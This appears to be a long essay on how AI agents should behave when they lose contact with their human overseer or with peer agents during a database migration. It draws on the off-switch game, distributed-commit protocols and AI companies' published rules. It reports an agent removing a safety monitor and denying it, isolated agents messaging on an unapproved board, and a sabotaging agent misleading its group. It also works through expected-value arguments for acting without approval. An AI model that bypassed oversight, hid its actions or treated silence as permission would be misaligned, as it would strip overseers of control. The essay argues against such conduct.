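On these figures, asking and then acting if nobody answers does better than both of the other policies. Its expected value is 9*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 5*q*. So an agent that cares only about expected value will ask and then treat silence as a yes. Doing nothing when nobody answers would lower the expected value by 4(1 − *q*), by the agent's own estimate.

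### When the engineer sees less than the agent

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, and proves that the agent may then have a reason to avoid being switched off even if the human is perfectly rational. The agent can always defer to a fully informed, rational human, and it never needs to defer when it is fully informed itself. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the agent less doesn't reliably make the agent defer more.

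A small example shows how bypassing a rational engineer can pay. The agent knows whether the copy is clean or has gaps, and the engineer knows whether finance has moved its billing run. Each possibility has a probability of one half, independently of the other. The switch-over is worth:

| | Billing run unchanged | Billing run moved |
|---|---|---|
| Copy is clean | 10 | 2 |
| Copy has gaps | 10 | −10 |

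If the agent asks every time, an engineer who knows that the run has moved expects an average value of −4 and refuses. On nights when the copy is clean, asking is therefore worth 5, compared with 6 for acting alone. The best joint policy is for the agent to ask only when the copy has gaps.

In this example, the company can remove the agent's reason to bypass the engineer by attaching the evidence to the request. An engineer who knows the copy is clean will approve in both cases, so asking is also worth 6. If a degraded channel delivers the question but drops the attachment, the agent may again have a reason to bypass the engineer.

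### Why silence shouldn't widen permission

If the value of information doesn't give an agent enough reason to hold back, the company needs a rule that doesn't depend on it. The natural candidate is that an agent that can't reach its overseer may do at most what it was already allowed to do. Several arguments support this rule, some more strongly than others.

The best reason not to act alone is that oversight exists to check the agent's own estimate. The figure of 4 for acting alone is correct only if the chance of success really is 90%. If it is below 83%, acting alone does more harm than good, and the agent can't tell from its own confidence whether that is the case. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the same reason. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken views or harmful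 values without knowing it. Anthropic therefore wants Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

The agent's estimate may also be out of date, because whatever cut the link can damage the work as well. For example, if the link fails on 5% of nights when the copy is good and on 25% of nights when it is bad, a failure raises the chance of a bad copy from 10% to about 36% and lowers the value of the switch-over from 4 to about −11. An agent still using the 10% estimate would go ahead even though it should now expect a loss.

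This argument is weaker when the approval is a formality. If the engineer approves every retry of a failed copy without looking, the approval provides no check, and the company should probably stop requiring it. But the company, not the agent, knows which approvals are formalities.

A second argument is that if silence counted as permission, an agent that expected a refusal would have an incentive to avoid getting an answer. Its proposal would come to nothing if the link worked, but if the link were dead it would go ahead, an outcome the agent values at 4. Even without scheming by the agent, training that rewards finished jobs could reinforce a habit of sending requests when they are likely to go unanswered, such as at 3 a.m. to a crowded inbox.

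Agents sometimes interfere with the systems that monitor them. OpenAI said in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). This shows that a rule shouldn't rely on agents leaving the channel to their overseers intact, though it doesn't show that the agent wanted more permission.

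In a true team, where the agent shares the company's objective, this incentive mostly disappears, but outsiders are still a problem. If silence counted as permission, someone who wanted the switch-over to happen early could cause it just by jamming the engineer's phone. Under the opposite rule, jamming the phone can delay the job and force a rollback, but that is much easier to repair.

The last argument is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 20 migrations each have an independent 10% chance of failing, six or more will fail only about 1% of the time. If all 20 agents run on one model and share its mistake, all 20 migrations will fail together 10% of the time. The expected value is 80 points in both cases, so this argument matters only to a company that minds one large loss more than the same losses spread out. Most do, because they have a limited number of people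 to clean up. Shared mistakes also mean that an agent can't replace the engineer by asking a peer built on the same model, since the peer may well have missed the same fault.

### The case for acting anyway

The obvious objection is that the overseer would have said yes. Users of Claude Code approve the great majority of its permission requests, so an agent that always predicted approval would usually be right.

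But agents ask for approval because people refuse some requests. OpenAI addresses a related point in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Under a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model may help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. If the engineer nearly always approves some kind of request, that is a good reason for the engineer to approve the whole class in advance, but not for the agent to approve it on the engineer's behalf.

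Delay is a more serious objection, because it causes harm even when nobody makes a mistake. Askell and colleagues themselves write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". On the agent's figures, the rule lowers the expected value of each request by 4(1 − *q*), which is 0.04 if the link delivers 99% of replies but 2 if it delivers half of them. This suggests spending money on a better link or on more people who can reply. If a second engineer is independently reachable 80% of the time, the chance of a reply rises from 50% to 90%, and the value of asking rises from 4.5 to 8.1.

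Emergencies are harder, because an old doctrine in English law, agency of necessity, lets an agent exceed its authority when it can't reach the person it acts for. The master of a ship, for example, could sell a rotting cargo if there was no practical way to get the owner's instructions. Courts apply the doctrine narrowly. In 1921 a railway company lost a case after selling a delayed load of tomatoes without contacting the owner, which it could have done.

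The doctrine works partly because a court can examine the decision afterwards and make the master or the railway pay, and partly because one master's bad judgement isn't repeated on every other ship the same night. Neither condition holds for an AI agent, so the analogy gives less support than it seems to. Still, it shows that judges in a sensible legal system have considered this problem and allowed exceptions.

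Whether an agent should have an emergency exception, which lets it act without permission, depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one night in 1,000, and acting without permission would save 500 points. Suppose the agent also raises a false alarm on one night in 200 and does 150 points of harm each time. The exception then gains an average of 0.5 points a night and loses 0.75. If the agent raised false alarms on only one night in 1,000, the loss would fall to 0.15 and the exception would be worthwhile. A company can estimate these rates by testing the agents on staged emergencies, and then write the exception into their permissions.

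In emergencies nobody foresaw, following the rule will sometimes produce a worse result than a wise agent would have achieved by breaking it. The agent can still take any protective action it is already allowed to take, such as saving a snapshot or raising an alarm by every route it has. Accepting the remaining losses means that nobody has to trust an agent's judgement about when its limits apply.

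### Permission given in advance

Permission given in advance answers most of these objections. The company might write, for example, that the agents may switch over if all record counts and checksums match and nobody has changed the finance calendar since midnight.

Say that tests on past migrations show that these conditions stop 80% of the bad switch-overs and 5% of the good ones. The value of going ahead under them is:

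0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 7.55

This is less than the 9 points from asking a reliable engineer, but much better than the 4 from acting on the agent's confidence or the 0 from doing nothing. The company still accepts some risk, because the engineer may know about a problem that no condition covers. If it doesn't want that risk, it shouldn't delegate the switch-over. Either way, a person makes the decision beforehand, using the test results.

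The conditions under which an agent may act without approval should be facts that somebody else could check. A condition such as "if you are confident the data is correct" leaves the decision to the agent.

Advance permission for the switch-over is safer if it doesn't depend on the engineer's silence. Adding "and if the engineer hasn't replied by 4:30" would still formally be advance permission, since a person granted it and silence only triggers it. But it brings back the incentive problem, because the agent, or an attacker, can gain permission by making sure that no reply arrives. Without that clause, the agent has the same permissions whether or not the engineer is reachable, and a reachable engineer can still say no. If silence has to be a condition, a separate system that the agents can't influence should confirm that the engineer was contacted and didn't answer.

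### Leases

A permission given in advance can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply, and a company that has lost contact with the agent can't withdraw it. A lease solves this by expiring at a set time unless somebody renews it.

Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone else change the file without that computer's agreement. If the computer crashes or its link fails, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out before allowing the change. A fault can slow the system down, but it can't make a computer treat an outdated copy as current. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases worked well because they keep these waits brief.

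An agent's lease covers its work. If the engineer wants the repointing agent to stop but can't reach it, the agent will stop by itself when the lease ends. A lease needs a working link only while things are going well, so it is more dependable than a stop command, which can't get through if the link is down when the agent has to stop.

The agent and the company's system have to agree on when the lease ends, even though messages between them take time. Suppose the agent requests a 30-minute lease at 3:00:00, the system grants it at 3:00:04, and the reply arrives at 3:00:09. If the agent starts counting when the reply arrives, it will stop at 3:30:09, five seconds after the lease has expired on the system's side. If it counts from its own request, it will stop at 3:30:00, four seconds before the lease expires. It also needs a margin in case its clock is slow, since a clock that runs 1% slow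 stretches 30 minutes by about 18 seconds.

How long should a lease be? Let each renewal cost *c* in the engineer's attention. Let occasions when the engineer needs to stop the agent but can't reach it arise at a rate of λ an hour, with harm of *h* for every hour that the agent carries on. With a lease of *L* hours, the agent carries on for *L*/2 hours on average, so the expected cost an hour is:

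*c*/*L* + λ*hL*/2

This is lowest when *L* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)). If a renewal costs $5 (*c*), such occasions arise once in 500 hours (λ = 1/500) and the harm is $1,000 an hour (*h*), the best lease is about 2.2 hours. If the harm is 100 times greater, at $100,000 an hour, the best lease is a tenth as long, or about 13 minutes.

An automatic system can renew leases with much less effort than a person can, but its renewals show only that the link works, and the engineer may be asleep. A company might sensibly use both an automatic lease of a few minutes, to detect a dead link, and a longer lease that a person has to renew.

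Permission to carry out the fallback also shouldn't expire with the lease. If the repointing agent's permission to change the login service expires while the old database is locked, the agent needs a standing permission to unlock it, or the job will be stuck. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't start a ten-minute step with eight minutes left on its lease.

### Continuing with the steps that don't need an answer

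Losing an approval stops the step that needs it, and often nothing else. When the engineer stops replying, the agents can go through the remaining steps and sort them:

| Step | Already approved? | Can the agents undo it alone? | While the engineer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare copied records with the originals | Yes | Nothing to undo | Continue |
| Copy the remaining records | Yes | Yes | Continue |
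| Redirect another service | Yes | Yes, but it lengthens a rollback | Continue while there is time to undo it |
| Tell customers that the move is complete | No | No | Wait |
| Retire the old database | No | No | Wait |

The company may want a tighter limit, such as no more redirections after 30 minutes of silence.

Selective continuation can prevent much of the delay. If the agents have three hours of other work when the engineer goes silent, the job is delayed only if the silence lasts longer than that, so a five-hour silence delays it by two hours. Some of this work will be wasted if the engineer says no. But if preparing the switch-over costs $20 and avoids an hour of half-migrated running when the engineer approves, a 90% chance of approval gives an expected saving of $360.

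The agents also have to make sure an engineer can still say no. Each step in the table might be harmless alone, but if the agents keep going until the backup is deleted at 9 a.m., an engineer who refuses at 9:15 can no longer restore the old database from it. Messaging customers has a similar effect, because the company would have to retract the message if the engineer refused. An agent that works this way has made the decision for the engineer, even though it stayed within each of its permissions.

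### An approval that may not be one

A bad link can also deliver something that looks like an answer. The copying agent might relay that the engineer has agreed, or a "yes" sent at 2:58 might arrive at 5:10.

Askell and colleagues say Claude should treat what a subordinate agent sends back as information, not as an instruction from a "principal", their word for someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to. On this view, a peer's message that the engineer said yes is only a report of an approval, and the repointing agent should look for the approval itself. If the engineer signed the approval digitally, with a code that only the engineer's key can produce, the agent could verify it no matter how many peers had passed it on.

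They also want Claude to be more careful about doubtful messages that unlock behaviour than about those that ask for more caution. This suits a degraded channel, because acting on a false "stop" would only delay the migration or cause an unnecessary rollback, while acting on a false "go" could retire the only complete database.

Signatures don't help with the late "yes", because it is genuine but may describe a situation that has passed. The engineer's approval should name what it approves and for how long, for instance "the database as checked at 2:50, valid until 3:30". If the agents have begun a rollback since 2:50, they can see that the approval no longer applies.

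### What the written rules require

AI companies and governments have written rules that bear on this problem, mostly without making lost contact their main subject.

Anthropic relies largely on the model's judgement. On long tasks, Askell and colleagues want Claude to look for ways to avoid delays while it waits for people, such as finding a way to ask them a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and working on other things in the meantime. They consider a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action. If Anthropic itself tells Claude to pause or stop, they want it to comply even if it disagrees, because this "null action" is rarely harmful. Stopping can still do harm in some cases, such as when it leaves a database half-migrated, so the agents need a prepared fallback as well as a willingness to stop.

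Claude's guidelines treat a compromised chain of authority separately, for example if somebody steals the model. Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. Silence isn't evidence of such a compromise, and an agent whose engineer stops replying still has legitimate instructions to follow. If someone has captured the agent's channel, it may still receive plenty of messages, but it should stop acting on them. Neither situation gives the agent new authority.

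OpenAI's rules have changed recently. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required every agreed scope of autonomous work to include a shutdown timer or something similar, which in effect made the scope a lease. When the time ran out, the model was supposed to stop until an appropriate person confirmed a new scope. That version also required models to default to inaction if two of its highest-level rules conflicted.

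The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on human oversight. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get round monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that they should report evidence of compromised oversight and shouldn't evade a restriction by delegating the work. They should also treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. This rule is useful because an agent that hears nothing for hours might well start to suspect it is in a simulation.

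The same revision made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference. If a company's broad instructions override this default, the company shouldn't count on an unattended agent to control side effects.

The clearest rule on lost communications comes from the military. If communications degrade or fail, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The weapon can therefore act only on permission it already has. The directive doesn't forbid weapons that select targets without further human input, but it generally requires senior officials to review them before development and again before fielding,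 which amounts to delegating in advance. It also requires systems to finish an engagement within a set time and area, or else stop or ask the operator, which works something like a lease.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act don't settle what a high-risk system may do when it loses contact with its overseers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, but a stop button is useless if its signal can't reach the system. Article 15 requires resilience to faults and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. A provider could comply by designing a good fallback, but would have to decide for itself what the system may do during the outage.

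OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommended human approval for consequential actions and an orderly fallback for agents interrupted partway through a task. It came out when few companies ran agents overnight and is now mainly of historical interest.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, but they favour rules when errors would be severe, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when people might exploit the lack of a firm commitment. An irreversible action taken while nobody can approve it can easily meet all three conditions. By their standard, a firm rule should therefore limit what the agent may do, and the agent can use its judgement within that limit.

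Writing a rule in a document also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec, as Constantin notes, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The company can enforce the limit outside the model by withholding the password needed to retire the old database. A separate system would issue the password only after checking the engineer's signature or the conditions the company set in advance, and would make it expire with the lease. Without the password, an agent that convinced itself to make the switch-over at 4 a.m. could not carry it out.

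## Staying consistent with peers who cannot be reached

Permission limits don't stop two agents from interfering with each other, since the company may have allowed both conflicting steps. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because a payment recorded on two computers has to take effect on both or on neither.

### Two-phase commit

A transaction is a group of changes that must all take effect or all be cancelled. Committing a transaction makes its changes permanent, and aborting it cancels them. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the classic method for a transaction spread over several computers. In this method, called two-phase commit, one program acts as coordinator.

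Suppose the repointing agent coordinates the move of the billing service. The copying agent has to make the new billing records the official ones, and the repointing agent has to redirect the traffic.

1. The repointing agent asks the copying agent whether it is ready.
2. The copying agent locks the billing records, saves everything it needs to either finish or cancel, and votes yes. If it can't get ready, it votes no and cancels its part.
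3. If the vote is yes and the repointing agent is also ready, the repointing agent makes a permanent record of the decision to commit and sends it. If the vote is no, or doesn't arrive in time, it sends "abort".
4. The copying agent carries out the decision and unlocks the records.

Before it votes, the copying agent can abort at any time. Skeen and Stonebraker (1983), in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, point out that every participant has to give up this right before any of them can commit.

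Suppose the link fails just after the copying agent votes yes. The repointing agent may have received the vote and redirected billing, or it may have timed out and cancelled, but the copying agent can't tell which. If it finishes its part and the repointing agent has cancelled, traffic still goes to the old records. If it cancels and the repointing agent has committed, traffic goes to new records that aren't official. So it has to wait, and meanwhile the records stay locked and customers can't pay. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call this the "uncertainty period".

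An agent should avoid steps that it can neither finish nor undo alone, such as voting yes to a joint action, because it may then have to wait for peers it can't reach. Skeen and Stonebraker proved that if a broken link can lose messages, no procedure lets both sides always reach the same decision without waiting.

This is because the link could be cut at any point in a run that ends with both agents committing. Both would abort if it were cut at the start, and both would commit if it were cut at the end. At the earliest point where a cut would lead at least one agent to commit, only one agent has changed its state since the previous point, so the other would still abort. A cut at that moment therefore leaves them with different decisions. The same reasoning underlies the two generals problem.

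The agents can still shorten the uncertainty period. If the copying agent does all the slow copying before it votes, it might wait only two seconds for each decision, or 80 seconds over 40 services. If the link fails once every 100 hours, the chance that it fails during those 80 seconds is about 1 in 4,500.

Where the agents record the decision also matters. Gray and Lamport attribute the blocking to the coordinator holding the only record. Both migration agents can still reach the new database, so the company could add a write-once slot for each service to the database's status table. The repointing agent must write "commit" there before it acts. A copying agent stuck after its vote can read the slot and, if it is empty, write "abort" and cancel safely. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the database still connects the two agents. An agent that also loses contact with the database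 has to wait.

### What three-phase commit adds

Skeen's *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (1981) added a step so that a crash wouldn't leave the surviving computers stuck. After all the computers vote yes, the coordinator sends "prepare to commit" and waits for acknowledgements before it sends "commit", so no computer commits until all of them have been told that every vote was yes.

If the coordinator crashes, the survivors choose a backup coordinator, which decides from its own state. It first brings the other survivors into that state, so that if it crashes too, the next backup will make the same choice. If the backup has voted but not received "prepare to commit", nobody can have committed yet, so it aborts. If it has received "prepare to commit", it commits.

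Skeen assumed that the network never fails, so a silent computer must have crashed. But if a link is cut, a silent computer may still be running. Suppose the repointing agent receives the yes vote and sends "prepare to commit", but the link fails before the message arrives. The repointing agent concludes that the copying agent has crashed, and commits. The copying agent has only voted, so it concludes that the repointing agent has crashed, and aborts. Both agents followed the rule, but billing is now split between two databases.

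Skeen and Stonebraker call it "senseless" for two sites to use anything more elaborate than two-phase commit unless both can usually tell a crash from a broken link. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) also says two-phase commit is often preferable, with each participant running on a group of computers that can survive the loss of some members.

### Split brain and majority votes

Choosing a backup coordinator creates another danger, because the old one may still be running. When two parts of a system lose contact and each takes charge, engineers call it split brain. Gray and Lamport complain that a classic textbook never explained what a program should do if two other programs both claim to be the coordinator.

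The usual protection is a majority quorum, where an action needs the agreement of more than half of a fixed group. Any two majorities share at least one member, so the two sides of a network split can't both have one. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit stores the decision with such a group. A group of three can lose one member and carry on, and a group of five can lose two. Each new coordinator takes a higher number than the last, and members refuse requests numbered lower than one they have already answered. The new coordinator also has to ask a majority what they have accepted and continue with any decision that may already have been made. For five participants and protection against one failure, Paxos Commit takes 17 messages, compared with 12 for two-phase commit.

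A majority of two voters is both of them, so the copying and repointing agents can't use this method by themselves. If the company also gives the checking agent a vote, whichever of the other two can reach it can proceed. Suppose each voter is available 99% of the time, independently of the others. Two voters are both available 98% of the time, but at least two out of three are available 99.97% of the time. A fourth voter would lower that figure slightly, since three would then have to agree. The vote settles only which agent acts and can't replace the engineer's approval.

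When a majority votes to put a new site in charge, it also has to make sure that site has all the changes the old one accepted, as GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows. Maintenance work cut off the software-hosting company's main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. Control programs elsewhere formed a majority and put the West Coast databases in charge without making sure they had all the changes. The East Coast databases had accepted several seconds of changes that hadn't reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases.

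By the time engineers were working out how to switch back to the East Coast databases, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes, and switching back would have put those changes at risk. GitHub chose to protect the data even though this slowed recovery, and its service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

### Consistency or availability

GitHub's choice illustrates a general limit. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, define three properties that people want from a shared service:

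- Consistency means that the service behaves as if there were one copy of the data and each operation happened at a single instant.
- Availability means that every request to a working computer eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the service keeps its guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

Gilbert and Lynch proved that no service can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of lost messages all at once. Suppose the computers are split into two groups and every message between the groups is lost. If someone changes a value in one group, that group must confirm the change to remain available. If someone then reads the value from the other group, that group must also respond. It hasn't heard about the change, so it returns the old value, which makes the service inconsistent.

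Clocks help, but they don't remove the limit. If the longest possible message delay is known, computers can use their clocks to detect lost messages. They then risk giving an outdated answer only when the network fails.

The choice between consistency and availability arises only during a cut, and the company can make it separately for each kind of action:

| Action during the cut | What the agent does | Reason |
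|---|---|---|
| Report progress to the support desk | Gives its last known figure, with the time | An old figure does little harm |
| Copy more records | Continues | No other agent writes to those records |
| Accept a change of billing address | Accepts it only in the official database | Two databases could end up with different addresses |
| Move another service | Waits | Both agents have to take part |

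An agent can also record an action it intends to take and carry it out once contact is restored. For example, if a customer asks to close an account, the agent can accept the request immediately and close the account later.

### Steps that are safe to repeat

An agent that gets no reply can safely repeat its instruction if the step is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. For example, it can repeat "Send billing traffic to the new database" but not "Switch billing to the other database", because a second switch would undo the first. For a payment, the agent can attach a unique number to the request, so that the server detects a repeat and returns the original result.

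Even idempotent instructions can do damage if they arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the repointing agent sends billing to the new database at 3:00 and back to the old one at 3:10. If a delayed copy of the 3:00 instruction arrives at 3:15, billing moves to the new database again. Numbering the instructions prevents this, because the server can ignore any instruction with a lower number than the last one it carried out.

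### Undoing a long job in stages

Two-phase commit suits steps that take seconds. If the agents migrated all 40 services in one transaction, at 10 minutes each, some records would stay locked for more than six and a half hours. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking such a job into a series of smaller transactions. Either all of them complete, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend those that completed.

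Compensating for a transaction does not fully undo it, because other people can see each small transaction as soon as it commits. If customers pay bills through the new database before a rollback, the agents have to copy those payments back to the old one. If the company has already emailed an invoice, it can only send a correction.

Compensating steps normally run in reverse order, according to documentation from the software company AxonOps. The agents copied the billing records and then redirected the traffic, so they have to return the traffic to the old database before clearing the new records. With the link down, the agent that copied the records can't ask its peer whether the traffic has moved back, but it can check directly. The company should forbid agents from undoing a step while a peer's later step still depends on it. Compensating steps should also be idempotent (safe to repeat),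 since an agent may crash halfway through one and have to restart it.

### Guessing what an absent peer will do

These methods work best if the company sets them up beforehand. If it hasn't, an agent has to guess what its peer will do, and each way of guessing relies on a different assumption about that peer. Reid and colleagues list six main ways groups of language-model agents fail, one of which is making wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.

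The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet somebody in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it. This works only if the same option stands out to both. If the agents have to choose one service to finish first, "the first in alphabetical order" and "the one most customers use" are both natural answers. Two copies of one model might tend to agree, but they have read different logs overnight, which could change what stands out to each.

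Stone and colleagues (2010) posed a related challenge called ad hoc teamwork: building an agent that works well with unfamiliar teammates without any agreement in advance. They proposed comparing two such agents by putting each in turn into the same randomly chosen teams and seeing which raised the teams' scores more. The agent assumes that its teammates are reasonably competent, but not that they think as it does, so it has to learn how they behave, usually by watching them.

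When the link breaks, the repointing agent can observe little except the new database. Suppose it thinks the copying agent is equally likely to have paused or carried on, and that an agent still copying would have a 90% chance of adding records each minute. After three minutes without a new record, the chance that the copying agent is still working falls to about 0.1%. But a crash would look exactly like a pause, so the repointing agent can't assume that its peer is waiting for it.

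In zero-shot coordination, agents trained separately have to cooperate the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that practise with copies of themselves settle on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately will probably settle on different ones. If each is equally likely to choose any of the nine, they score an average of 0.11 points.

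Other-play, a training method from Hu and colleagues, randomly relabels equivalent options during practice, so an agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice among them. The agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that differs from all the others. The method assumes that the partner was trained the same way and recognises the same options as equivalent.

The migration agents have an easier problem, because both can see the servers' names. If nine servers are equally good and a tenth is slightly slower, the rule "use the lowest-numbered of the nine" works better than choosing the slow one, as long as both agents know it. A written convention like this relies on the weakest assumption, that the peer will follow its instructions.

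### Dropping a shared goal

Sometimes an agent learns that a plan can't work, but its peer has no way of knowing. Cohen and Levesque (1991) argued that a joint intention is more than two people separately wanting the same thing. Two drivers who happen to take the same road can turn off whenever they like, but if they are driving in convoy and one relies on the other for directions, the leader can't turn off without telling the follower.

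In their account, the members of a team start with a mutual belief that they haven't achieved the goal and that they all want to. If a member privately concludes that the goal has been achieved, is impossible or no longer matters, it can stop pursuing that goal, but it takes on a new goal of making its conclusion mutually known. STEAM, the program that weighs whether to message its teammates, is based on this theory.

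A broken link makes this duty harder to carry out but doesn't cancel it. Suppose the copying agent finds that the new database is corrupting records. It should write "billing move abandoned, records unreliable" in the status table before clearing anything, and keep trying to tell the repointing agent until it receives an acknowledgement. Cohen and Levesque's standard of mutual belief is too strict for an unreliable link, because no number of confirmations would achieve it. More practically, the agent should leave the notice where its peer will look before taking its next step. Until the agent has evidence that the peer has read the notice, it should avoid anything that would do harm if the peer were still following the old plan.

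### Approved ways to restore contact

An agent can often do better than guess if it can find another route to its peer, but the company must have approved that route. The AI evaluator METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board.

The migration agents are in a different position, because the company wanted them to be in contact and a fault separated them. They can use a backup link the company has provided, write to the status table, or ask the engineer to connect them. They shouldn't hide messages in customer records or borrow another program's account, even to say something useful. An agent may not know whether a link is down because of a fault or because somebody closed it on purpose, perhaps to contain a security problem. If it uses only approved routes, and the engineer can read everything sent over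 them, it doesn't have to guess. The agents would also need approval to ask the checking agent to pass on a message, since the company never gave it that job.

### When the link comes back

When contact returns, the agents can cause new damage if both immediately resume their old plans. Each should stay in its fallback until they have agreed on what happened.

When contact returns, the agents should first report what they did and what they assumed. The repointing agent might write, "Since 3:12 I have moved support and left billing alone. I assumed you had paused." Stating the assumption matters because, if the copying agent was working, the repointing agent may have to reconsider anything it did on that basis. Old messages may also arrive late, so the agents should start a new numbered session and not act on anything from the previous one.

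They should then compare the states of their work. Each agent can number its own changes and note the latest number it has seen from its peer. Suppose the copying agent's version of the service list includes 12 of its own changes and 7 of the repointing agent's, while the repointing agent's version includes 10 of the copying agent's changes and 9 of its own. Each version lacks changes that the other has, so the agents changed the list independently and may have a conflict. If the repointing agent's version had included all 12 of the copying agent's changes, it would have been the newer version.

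Neither agent should take the other's report on trust. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) tested groups of seven language-model agents on maths problems, with one agent sabotaging the group while claiming complete confidence. When the agents relied on each other's stated confidence, the four strongest fell from about 80% correct to between 41% and 50%. When they judged the answers for themselves, they stayed between 77% and 80%. A returning peer is more likely to be mistaken than hostile, but the agents should still check the databases themselves.

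Next, the agents can resolve conflicts by starting from the last state they shared and replaying both sets of changes in an agreed order. Most changes won't conflict after a short disconnection. If each side changes 1,000 randomly chosen records out of a million, only about one record will have changed on both sides. If the disconnection lasts ten times as long and each side changes 10,000, the number rises to about 100. Real changes are concentrated in busy accounts, so there would be more conflicts than this, but their number still tends to grow much faster than the length of the disconnection.

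GitHub sorted its unshared changes in a similar way. Users had already repeated some of them, engineers expected to reconcile others automatically, and for the rest they had to contact the users. A rule such as "the latest change wins" would be faster, but it could silently discard a customer's correct address if somebody saved an old one a minute later. The agents should apply such a rule only where the company has approved it, and send the other conflicts to a person.

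Before resuming, the agents also have to give the engineer back control over the decisions they made on their own during the silence. The engineer needs a short list of those decisions, which of them can still be reversed and until when, and which requests are still waiting. The agents should withdraw any request that no longer matches the state of the databases.

Agents should also check the work that has piled up. After its outage, GitHub had more than five million notifications to other services waiting. When the system began sending them, it discarded about 200,000 that had passed an internal time limit, and engineers had to pause the queue and extend the limit. In the migration, the agents should check their waiting instructions for any that have expired or been replaced by the reconciled plan. The engineer can then approve the switch-over for the databases as they now stand.

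## What language-model agents do when messages fail

Database programs usually reject a message they can't parse, but an agent built on a language model reads ordinary prose, so it can often carry on with a message that has lost half its content. Researchers have begun to measure how much damage incomplete messages do, mostly by checking whether the agents finish their tasks. Far fewer have studied how an agent behaves when the person it needs doesn't answer.

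### Breaking messages on purpose

Zhou and colleagues ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks. The tasks came from five domains: an online shop, a website's administration pages, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Each group used one of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B) and one of three layouts:

- In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision.
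- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- The flat layout is like the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence straight to the deciding agent.

The researchers interfered with three kinds of messages. Requests tell the worker what to do, observations return results from a website or tool, and evidence handoffs pass the worker's findings to the agent that will check or use them. The researchers dropped or delayed these messages, removed or altered part of their content, or replaced them with old ones.

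Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so a fairer measure counts only tasks that the same group completed without a fault. When a fault occurred, the sequential and hierarchical groups failed about 97% of those tasks, while the flat groups failed between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% for partly delivered messages and 26.3% for altered ones, but zero for evidence handoffs that never arrived. A missing message tends to leave the next agent visibly stuck, while a shortened one lets the work continue. Heartbeats can't detect a shortened message, because the sender is running and its message did arrive.

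A run could count as a failure even if the agents gave the right answer, as in the earlier case where the verifier accepted a message with evidence missing. A silent failure therefore doesn't always mean a wrong result. This strict standard suits the migration, because an engineer deciding whether to retire the old database needs the evidence as well as the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the underlying network and recorded what the agents saw. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58% of runs and as a timeout in 42%. Lost packets and broken connections caused timeouts too, so an agent can't work out the cause from a timeout alone.

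### A second path to the evidence

Across all the faults, flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential groups and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of this advantage came from cases where the evidence handoff was lost, in which the flat layout raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When a request or observation was lost, the layouts differed by less than one point, because the worker had nothing useful to send.

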